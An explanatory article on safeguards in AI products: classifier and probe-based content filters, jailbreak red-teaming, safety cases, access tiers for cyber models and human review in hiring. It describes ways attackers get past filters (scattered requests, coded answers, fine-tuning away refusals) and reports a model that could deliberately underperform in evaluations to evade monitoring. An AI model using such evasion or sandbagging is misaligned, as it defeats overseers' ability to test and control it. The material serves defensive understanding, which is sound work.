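# Safeguards in deployed AI products: content filters, human oversight and resistance to tampering

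## What these safeguards are and whom they have to stop

Safeguards in AI products are technical and organisational measures meant to prevent harmful uses of the product or harmful decisions based on its output. Some are software, such as a content filter, which inspects what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks what breaks a rule. Others are working rules, such as a requirement that a recruiter or a doctor look at a machine's recommendation before it takes effect. Others have to keep working even when the user doesn't want them to, like the camera in a car that checks whether the driver is watching the road. The provider, which develops the AI system or puts it on the market, usually shares responsibility for safeguards with the deployer, which uses the system in its own work, as an employer or a hospital does.

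### One request through a chatbot

A vaccine researcher could ask a chatbot why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing, and so could a person planning an attack. People in the field call such questions "dual-use". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's public account of how it tested and protected the model it released that September, lists this kind of troubleshooting among the help that OpenAI's monitoring restricts.

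The first safeguards apply at the account level. OpenAI can switch the model to a more cautious setting for users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and it applies age-specific limits to users it knows or predicts are under 18. Vetted life-sciences organisations can apply for wider access, but monitoring continues and the most dangerous categories stay blocked.

The text of the question then goes through an input check, which normally relies on a classifier, a model that gives a text or image a score for belonging to a category, here usually "harmful". Somebody has to choose the threshold above which the score leads to action, and what that action is. OpenAI starts with a fast classifier that sorts messages only by topic and passes anything on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a slower model for judgement. The British government's GOV.UK Chat uses a simpler check, which according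 to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* is another call to a language model, with a set of rules for it to apply. Some newer classifiers take the rule as an input. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes one that reads a written policy alongside the text and returns a verdict with its reasoning, so a team can change the policy without training a new classifier.

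If the question passes, it reaches the main model, which the provider has trained to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them. For biological misuse at least, OpenAI trains this behaviour separately from the classifiers so that the two layers do not fail on the same inputs, since a second layer that misses what the first one misses adds little protection.

The output check covers the answer. On higher-risk uses of Astra, classifiers monitor the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word) while it writes. If the activations suggest the start of harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines what the model has produced, and then it either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder alternative to blocking, in which the system gives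 the model extra instructions mid-conversation to steer its reply.

Later monitoring looks for misuse that no single message reveals. A user can split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces across sessions and accounts, so Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for account-level patterns. OpenAI may send an account that crosses a risk threshold to deeper automated review, and sometimes to a person, and may restrict, suspend or ban the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company also notifies law enforcement when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

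Each layer can let a harmful request through, which is a miss, or block a harmless one, which is a false positive. The refusal rate, meaning the share of all traffic that a filter blocks, is a poor guide to either error because it counts right and wrong blocks together. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, measured both errors for OpenAI. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Per thousand requests of each kind, misses fell from 338 to 171, while false positives rose from 10 to 47. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many harmless requests arrive for each harmful one. A public chatbot must receive vastly more harmless requests than harmful ones, though SecureBio's benign requests are presumably much closer to harmful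 ones than an average question is.

### One decision through a hiring tool

The second kind of safeguard consists mostly of people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of an imagined tool for job interviews. Applicants record video answers to questions, which one module transcribes. Another module, trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, gives each person a fit score from 0 to 100 percent. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview, but can ignore them.

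The tool is known to transcribe bad audio less accurately, and its accuracy drops further when the applicant's first language is not English, so a good candidate can end up with a low score. Human oversight, in which assigned people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks, is supposed to deal with this. Gaube and colleagues insist that oversight has to be assigned and does not arise incidentally when someone happens to be near the system.

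In the example, the manager sees a warning when the audio is poor or the transcript is full of errors, and can then set the score aside and judge the applicant directly. This is an override, a reviewer's decision to change or reject the system's output. A technician watches the scores of whole groups of applicants, because bias against one group may not be visible in any single file. A compliance officer judges whether reported problems amount to unfairness. The technician and the compliance officer can each stop the scoring module. Writing this down revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

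The last safeguard is the appeal. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, UK employers have been able to use automated decision-making since February 5, 2026, subject to safeguards and a right to challenge it. Another firm, Blake Morgan, explains in *When the computer says no* that candidates can contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. But an appeal only helps applicants who know that a machine scored them, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that employers must be more transparent.

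The chatbot's chain is almost entirely software that acts within seconds, whereas nearly everything in the hiring chain needs someone to spend time. In the example from Gaube and colleagues, the manager who is supposed to doubt the score also answers to a group leader for finishing quickly.

### Who acts against a safeguard

The least serious threat to a filter is a curious user testing a jailbreak they saw online. A jailbreak is an input that makes a product give what its safeguards are meant to withhold. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, and it is far more serious because an attacker does not need a new method for each question. For similar reasons, OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer on biological weapons getting past one layer, since it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

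Determined experts are harder to stop. Providers and governments imitate them with red teams, which attack a safeguard to find its weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one model using a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking another model, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and a new method, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The same filter may therefore stop a curious user but only delay an expert. Newer systems may be harder to jailbreak. Four private red teams found no jailbreak in Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. However, OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, which it then worked to close, and it thinks some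 universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type.

A customer who can modify the model can get past its safeguards much more easily. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its numerical parameters, so anyone can run and change it. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, can alter what the model refuses. The UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals from open-weight models, that the customer can switch off any separate monitoring, and that the developer cannot repair a copy running on someone else's machine. Fine-tuning through a provider's own interface can also create gaps in the safeguards. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to disable a safeguard when the user controls the model or device that contains it.

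These safeguards also have to stop drivers, who rarely mean any harm. Drivers find the reminders to watch the road annoying, and they own the car, so an easy way to silence the reminders will attract people who would never attack a chatbot.

Problems with human review usually start inside the organisation, with reviewers who are short of time but have no wish to defeat the safeguard. Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at watching passively for long stretches, and that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance of the machine's output. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Gaube and colleagues consider it worse than an ordinary lapse to make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, an arrangement that looks like control from outside.

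The reviewer's employer may prefer to avoid a legal duty. UK law attaches extra obligations to significant decisions that a machine makes alone, so an employer benefits from describing its tool as "decision support". A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* records that the ICO published its findings on March 31, 2026, after engaging with over 30 employers. Most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, but according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), the tools were in practice making solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement. The legal test for meaningful involvement is whether a person had real influence on the outcome. Blake Morgan presents this as a mistake by the employers rather than evasion, though the difference is small for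 a rejected applicant.

OpenAI has recently added the model itself to those that safeguards have to stop. *Path to Astra* (2026) names two routes to serious harm in cybersecurity, and one is a model taking unauthorised actions without a malicious user.

### Why filters and reviewers need different tests

An adversary chooses the input and can try again. If a filter fails on 1% of attack attempts, and the attempts are assumed for simplicity to be independent, someone who makes 100 of them has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting through at least once. The average failure rate doesn't show this risk, which is why one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests counts the model as successful only if it withstands all *n* attacks. Safeguard tests also have to include people or programs that adapt their attacks to the responses they get.

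A manager who misses 1% of the machine's errors will keep missing about 1%, because applicants don't resubmit the same video a hundred times until an error gets through. The relevant measure is the share of errors that tired people catch while working through a normal queue. One way to estimate it is to add seeded cases, which contain a known error, to the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Hiring a red team to outwit the manager would mostly test resistance to deliberate attack, which is not the main concern here.

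This division works well as a rule of thumb for choosing a test, but it has exceptions. Filters also fail in ordinary ways, by blocking harmless questions, and Gaube and colleagues say an overseer's duties include spotting malicious manipulation.

### Three levels of "working"

A provider or employer who says a safeguard is in place may mean that it exists, that it works in ordinary use (when nobody is trying to defeat it and the workload is normal), or that it works under pressure. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.

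With filters the gap can be very large. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the harmful requests in SecureBio's test. In another test in OpenAI's system card, it refused 5.8% of a set of high-risk biological prompts written by automated attackers. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI ran the second test on the model alone, without the product's filters, and the attackers had built the prompts specifically to beat earlier models. Even so, the first number alone would have given a badly wrong idea of how well the model's own refusals stand up to attack. Astra refused 97.3% of the same prompts, which is a real improvement, but it is evidence mainly about similar attacks.

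Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures at both of the upper levels for an earlier set of filters. The filters raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38% and cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then paid outsiders to break the system, and they found one universal jailbreak. An accurate description of the filters needs all three results, because a low success rate over many attempts is compatible with one method that works nearly every time.

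Human review comes under pressure from volume and deadlines. A manager with ten applicants and a free morning may catch every garbled transcript, but with four hundred applicants and a time-to-hire target may open none of the videos, even though the formal review process is the same. The ICO found that at many employers, the person in the process was not meaningfully involved even in everyday recruitment.

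## Stating what a safeguard must prevent and arguing that it does

Nobody can check whether a safeguard works until someone has written down what it should prevent and who might attempt it. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, gives providers of frontier models five steps for evaluating their safeguards. The provider states its requirements, describes the safeguards it plans to use, documents evidence that they are sufficient, and plans regular reassessment. It then decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are good enough. An accompanying template turns the steps into questions for the provider to answer.

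The institute sorts the safeguards in the plan into three classes. System safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, apply to people who already have access to the product. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, stop people from getting access. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time, for example by paying outsiders to report new jailbreaks. If a plan lists only filters, the developer has no planned response when somebody posts a working jailbreak online. The institute excludes protection against theft of the model from its scheme, although a thief with a copy would escape nearly all the safeguards in it.

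Evidence can come from red teams, fixed sets of test requests or automated attacks. The institute wants third parties to gather this evidence or assess what the provider gathered. It would also like providers to show outsiders the reasoning behind the final decision and to publish that reasoning, redacted where necessary.

### From a usage policy to a testable requirement

A usage policy might forbid customers to use a model for malicious cyberattacks, which puts a duty on the customer. The institute's first step moves the duty to the provider, whose safeguards must now prevent customers from being able to carry out such attacks. It advises providers to add which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. Without those additions, the reworded sentence is a promise to stop everyone forever, and no test could confirm that. A version that a tester could use might read:

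> A person working alone, with no security training and less than $30,000, must not get useful help with more than 5 of the 100 requests on our network-intrusion list within 200 hours of trying.

The numbers are only illustrations, but each part of the requirement determines part of the test. The list defines the harm, and specialists have to write it. The description of the attacker sets the minimum skill and money the provider's testers need. The 5 requests and 200 hours define how much failure the provider will tolerate. The provider should also state its assumptions, for instance that the attacker has only an ordinary account. This requirement doesn't cover a professional criminal group, which would need a separate one.

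The hard part is justifying 200 hours rather than 20 or 2,000. The justification has to connect the hours testers spend with harm in the world.

### The example safety case

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) make that connection for an imagined provider in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The format predates its use in AI, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a UK defence standard. The simplest safety case for a model is that it lacks the ability to do harm. Clymer and colleagues assume that this argument has failed, so their safety case depends on the safeguards.

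Their top-level claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not add more than a set amount of expected large-scale harm, measured for example in deaths per year. It rests on five main premises:

1. The assistant can push risk over the limit only by helping novices along one known route to harm. The evidence is experts' reading of tests of the model's dangerous capabilities.
2. The safeguard tests don't overstate how well the safeguards work. This requires realistic requests, safeguards no stronger than those in the product, testers who are better than real novices, and a model that behaves the same way in the test as after release.
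3. The calculation that turns test results into risk doesn't understate the risk. Here the evidence is expert judgement.
4. The provider will correct a dangerous deployment within a month, and risk cannot cross the limit sooner than that.
5. The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the product does. The evidence is mainly the provider's own commitments.

In the test, red-team members try to get answers to the listed requests, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model would be with no safeguards. Each tester's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the search, so the provider instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds to their recorded time. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity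 checks, and experts adjust for illegal methods that testers cannot use.

The provider then needs what the paper calls an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. Annual risk is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep going. The provider calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk in a world without the assistant. (The paper's formula for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, which looks like a misprint given its own definitions.)

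The red team's results enter through the success curve. If p₁ is the curve for the unprotected assistant and p₂ the curve for the safeguarded one, then

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

Here r is a number of requests, Q is the number a novice makes per day, and E(r) is the extra days needed to get r requests past the safeguards. In words, the novice gets as far as they would without safeguards, but E(r) days later.

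Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice needs 40 answers and can use two a day, so the project would take 20 days with an unprotected assistant. Based on the red team's results, evading the safeguards would add 60 days, for a total of 80. Assume also that there are ten attempts a year, that half of novices would persist for 20 days but only 4% for 80, and that one in 20 of those who finish succeeds. The unprotected assistant would then allow 10 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.25 successes a year, and the safeguarded one 0.02. If the project takes 100 days without any assistant and 2% of novices persist that long, there would be 0.01 successes a year anyway. The safeguarded product therefore adds 0.01 successes a year, or one per century. The provider multiplies that rate by the damage each success would cause and compares the result with the limit.

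But the added risk triples if 8% of novices, rather than 4%, would persist for 80 days. That share is estimated from a survey of experts, and red-teaming cannot improve the estimate. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than having no model.

Testing continues after release. If risk is forecast to exceed the limit, the provider has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. The one-month period is arbitrary, but a simulation helps to defend it. In the simulation, novices begin their projects at random times, a universal jailbreak suddenly appears, and from that day the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. In the run that Clymer and colleagues present, risk took three months to reach the limit because the projects are slow.

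### Where the argument is weakest

The inference from paid testers to real attackers is the most doubtful. Clymer and colleagues take several measures to make the testers stronger than the attackers. The provider hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays bonuses for success and drops the weakest performers. It gives them no shares in the company, because a shareholder would want the product to launch. Testers can also pick the easiest requests, whereas attackers need the specific answers their project requires. All of this makes it plausible that the average tester is better than the average novice attacker.

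However, a novice can copy a jailbreak that someone else found. Once the product is public, far more people will look for weaknesses than the provider could hire, many of them out of curiosity, and any of them can publish a method that works. The relevant comparison is therefore between the best method the red team finds and the best method anyone finds. Suppose each capable person who looks has an independent 0.5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. A team of 20 then has about a 10% chance of finding at least one, while 1,000 outsiders have a chance of over 99%.

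Because of this problem, Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release, with testers searching social media and black markets and buying jailbreaks if necessary. The premise then depends on how soon the provider hears of a new method. In the simulated case, it would have about two months to find out and would need the third month to respond. The provider might never hear of a good jailbreak that a group finds and keeps private. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak does not attract more attempts, which seems optimistic.

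The premise that a model behaves the same way in tests as after release is less well supported than it was in 2025. One piece of evidence for it was that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. The other piece of evidence was that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm, and OpenAI's finding doesn't affect that.

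For some harms the argument may not work. If an attacker needs only a few answers, or a few days, a month is far too slow, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work. Harms with many possible routes are also difficult, because no list of requests will represent them all. They suggest testing the tasks that are easiest to get help with, on the theory that someone who can't get help with those won't get help with the rest. Cyberattacks could pose both problems. For such cases, the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions hardening the infrastructure that attackers would target.

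### Blocking, restricting access or requiring a human decision

Blocking an answer suits material that hardly anyone needs for a legitimate purpose. It suits much cybersecurity work less well, because a defender checking whether a patch works may have to run the attack the patch is meant to stop. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models.

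Restricting access makes the outcome depend on who is asking, which helps with dual-use requests like these if there is a way to recognise the defenders.

Requiring a human decision suits cases where the harm occurs only when someone acts on the output and a competent person could spot the mistake first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes a tool whose agents investigate security flaws and draft repairs, which engineers review and test before merging them into the software. This review protects the company against a bad repair but would not stop an attacker, who would approve their own attack. OpenAI uses a similar check against unauthorised actions by Astra itself. When its monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, its coding product, it may prompt the user to review the action. If the customer runs the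 model through the programming interface, where there may be nobody to ask, the task stops.

### Who gets Astra's advanced cyber functions

OpenAI began a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals, and later added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in defence. Anthropic took a narrower approach with its Mythos model, restricting it to a few companies, according to Neowin.

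OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) describes two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general model without the product's usual cyber filters. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specially for security work, including finding and testing ways to exploit flaws. OpenAI measured how often each version completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference for these requests because the model's own training still led it to refuse, so the barrier that matters is the one between Blue and Red.

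When OpenAI released Astra in September, it limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to Daybreak Blue afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported that the group with full access included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would initially interfere with legitimate work more than it intended them to in the long run.

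On November 5, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a specialised successor, trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, with stricter identity and account checks and closer monitoring. Daybreak includes thousands of security professionals, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland have access to its cyber models.

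Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the refusals removed. They have a point about tasks that open-weight models already do well, since refusing to help defenders with those tasks doesn't stop attackers from doing them. The case for restriction is stronger for tasks that only the newest models can do.

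An access safeguard needs its own requirement that covers impostors, stolen accounts and approved customers who turn out to be dishonest. OpenAI relies on identity verification, monitoring and legal attestations, and since September 1 it has required hardware security keys for individual accounts. Its August announcement gives many figures on what approved users can get the models to do, but none on how often impostors get approved. A separate team working on identity checks, like the one Clymer and colleagues describe, could measure that rate.

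### What company frameworks require, and who checks

Companies set out their rules for dangerous capabilities in documents called frontier safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a risk area until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also meet this standard during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI applied the same standard to Astra in September 2026.

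The framework defines its capability thresholds fairly precisely. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if, given only a goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The rules also had practical consequences. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, weeks before it confirmed that level.

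The safeguard side is much vaguer, because "sufficiently minimized" doesn't specify an attacker, an amount of effort or a tolerated failure rate. OpenAI's September post on Astra is more specific about the harm. It requires safeguards to stop malicious actors from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, but it doesn't specify the actors' skill level or a passing score. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but people outside the company can't tell from the post whether a rate of 85% would have delayed the release.

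The Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the framework and recommends safeguards, consists of OpenAI's own leaders. Outside testers contribute evidence, but the company judges whether it is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides another kind of outside check by assessing the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It notes that new legislation increasingly builds the frameworks into reporting requirements. A regulator could then hold a company to its written commitments, but would have very little to enforce if the company had promised only to minimise risk "sufficiently".

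## Building a content filter and setting its threshold

A requirement such as "no more than 5 of these 100 requests in 200 hours" specifies how well a content filter must perform, but engineers still have to choose what text the filter checks, what examples it learns from and how much computing power it may use. They also have to choose the score at which the product blocks something, which is the choice ordinary users notice most.

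### What the filter checks

An input filter checks only the user's message. It is simple, and when it blocks a message, the model doesn't have to generate an answer. But the filter has to predict from the question alone what the answer would contain, and a vague question can lead to a dangerous answer.

An output filter has to work while the answer is being written, because chatbots display text as they produce it and cannot take back what the user has already read. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an output filter for Anthropic that gives a new score after every token (a word or part of a word). The score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the product stops the answer as soon as the score passes the threshold. On a sample of requests from a red-team exercise, attackers succeeded about 14% of the time against a model that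 relied only on its trained refusals. Adding an input filter cut this to 2%, and using both filters cut it to 0.5%.

However, each of the two filters checks only part of the exchange. An attacker can scatter a request across a long, harmless-looking message, or get the model to answer in coded language that looks harmless without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found both weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier system. They replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which scores the question and then keeps scoring the answer together with the question as the model writes it. Coded language is easier to recognise next to the request that set up the code. Anthropic's existing input classifiers worked well in this role without special training, but a fairly large model now had to check every answer, which increased the computation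 needed for filtering by about 50%.

### Learning from written rules

Training a filter for chemical-weapons content requires many examples of conversations that rarely happen. Anthropic generates them from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that names harmful and harmless kinds of content. In the chemical-weapons version from Sharma and colleagues, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without refusal training writes questions and answers for each category. Software then varies the examples by paraphrasing them, translating them and applying known jailbreak methods, and another model generates new attacks. Anthropic fine-tunes a language model on the results to produce the filter.

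The harmless list matters because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry could learn that all chemistry is dangerous. An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which was too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues expanded the harmless rules, varied the training data more and reset the thresholds. After these changes, filters for the same subject matter (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. Written rules also make updates easier, since the provider can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain.

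### Checking everything cheaply and a little of it carefully

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring every request with a model as capable as the one it protects could double the cost of the service. A cascade avoids most of this expense by running a cheap check on all traffic and passing only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate, more expensive one.

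The first check, which uses little compute, can raise many false alarms because the exchanges it flags get a closer check rather than a refusal. But it must miss few harmful exchanges, because nothing else in the filter examines what it lets through. Engineers therefore set its threshold low.

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, a small model checked all traffic and flagged about 10% of it for a classifier roughly three times its size. Together with more efficient software, this cut the compute needed for the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4. The small model then used about 77% of the remaining compute because it ran on all traffic, so any further large saving had to come from reducing the compute used by that first check.

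### The linear probe

The final version replaces the small model with a linear probe. The probe takes the main model's activations at each token, multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b

p(t) = σ(z(t))

Here ψ(t) is the activations at token t, W is the learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The function σ converts the raw score z(t) into a probability p(t) that the exchange is harmful. A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%. The probe worked best when it used activations from all the layers of the main model.

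Since the main model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one mid-sized open-weight model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small model.

The raw scores are jumpy, and one odd token could stop a harmless answer. In training, the probe's score is therefore an average over the latest M tokens:

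z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−M+1)] / M

Cunningham and colleagues used M = 16, so an isolated spike of 8 among zeros becomes 0.5, while a run of 16 high scores keeps its full value. After training, the system uses a running average that gradually gives older tokens less weight, because this requires storing only one number.

Another problem is that each training label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns to weapons. If every token counted equally in training, the shared paragraph would push the probe towards 50%, because it appears under both labels. The loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, therefore gives more weight to tokens with high scores:

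loss = Σ w(t) × BCE(y, σ(z̄(t)))

w(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. The sum in the second formula runs over the scored tokens s. τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

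Suppose the smoothed scores at three points in an exchange are −3, −2 and 4. The last point gets 99.7% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only about 0.03, compared with about 1.7 under equal weights, so training hardly penalises the probe for its low scores on the harmless opening. If the exchange is actually harmless, the same scores give a loss of about 4. This heavy penalty for a confident false alarm suits a filter that checks text as it appears, because a single flag can end the answer.

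When the probe's score passes its threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score combines the two:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier gives −4 (2%), the combined score is −0.7, or about 33%. Averaging helps because the two make different mistakes. In experiments on red-team exchanges, the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

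Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a similar design for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. Requests below the lower threshold pass, requests above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model judges those in between, about 8% of the total. The cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, though with wide error bars. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long inputs. Their preferred probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a short harmful passage can still produce a high score in a long document. Anthropic's probe has much the same property, since its running average needs to cross the threshold only once.

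### The cost, and two different refusal rates

Cunningham and colleagues tested the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. They ran it as a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without its verdicts reaching users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. They compared it with three earlier designs:

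| System | What checks the traffic | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Small model, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

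Sharma and colleagues estimated that their filters, the previous generation, added about 24% to the cost of running the main model. If that estimate is right, the final system would add less than 1%. Red teams also found serious weaknesses in the final system less often, per attempt, than in the other three.

The improvement in refusals is harder to describe because the two older figures available for comparison measure different things. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which suggests a fall of almost nine-tenths. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals when Sharma and colleagues applied their chemical-weapons filters to 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The previous generation in the table refused only 0.073%, but that is a share of production traffic, for a later version of the two-filter design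 with broader rules and a different main model to protect. Measured against the 0.073%, refusals fell by about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one, so the big gain was in cost.

### Why most blocks may be mistakes

Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, most of a filter's blocks can be mistakes if harmful exchanges are rare. At the reported rates, the probe escalates 55,000 of every 1,000,000 exchanges and the system blocks 500. If 10 of the million are truly harmful and the filter catches 95% of those, it blocks on average 9.5 harmful exchanges and about 490 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its blocks are correct.

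A filter's precision is the share of its blocks that are correct, and its recall is the share of harmful items that it catches. In the example, recall can be 95% while precision is 2% because there are about 100,000 harmless exchanges for every harmful one. Even if the filter wrongly blocks only one harmless exchange in 2,000, it makes about 50 wrong blocks for each correct one.

The figure of 10 harmful exchanges is an assumption, and precision depends heavily on it. With 100 harmful exchanges in the million and the same number of blocks, precision would be 19%. The true number could vary from week to week, because one persistent attacker can send hundreds of requests.

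A single block is therefore weak evidence against a user. In this example, if a provider closed accounts after one block, nearly all the customers it lost would be innocent. Repeated blocks are better evidence, although a toxicologist could also be blocked repeatedly.

The probe's own precision is far worse, since at most 10 of the 55,000 exchanges it escalates are harmful. That hardly matters, because a false alarm at that stage only uses some extra computing.

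### What each mistake costs

The best threshold depends on what happens when a score passes it. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that among exchanges with a score of 10%, one in ten really is harmful. If a miss costs M and a false positive costs F, blocking is the better choice whenever p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. This gives

threshold = F / (F + M)

When a profanity filter on a shop's chatbot misses a rude word, a customer sees it. A false positive might stop an angry customer from complaining about a broken kettle. If the shop considers a false positive twice as bad as a miss, the filter should block a message only if its estimated probability of being profane is above a threshold of 2/3.

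For a chemical-weapons filter, a miss could contribute to mass killing, while a false positive usually just annoys a student. If the provider considers a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold falls to about 0.01%. A filter that makes 50 wrong blocks for each correct one could then be well worth having, although the shop would switch off a profanity filter with that ratio.

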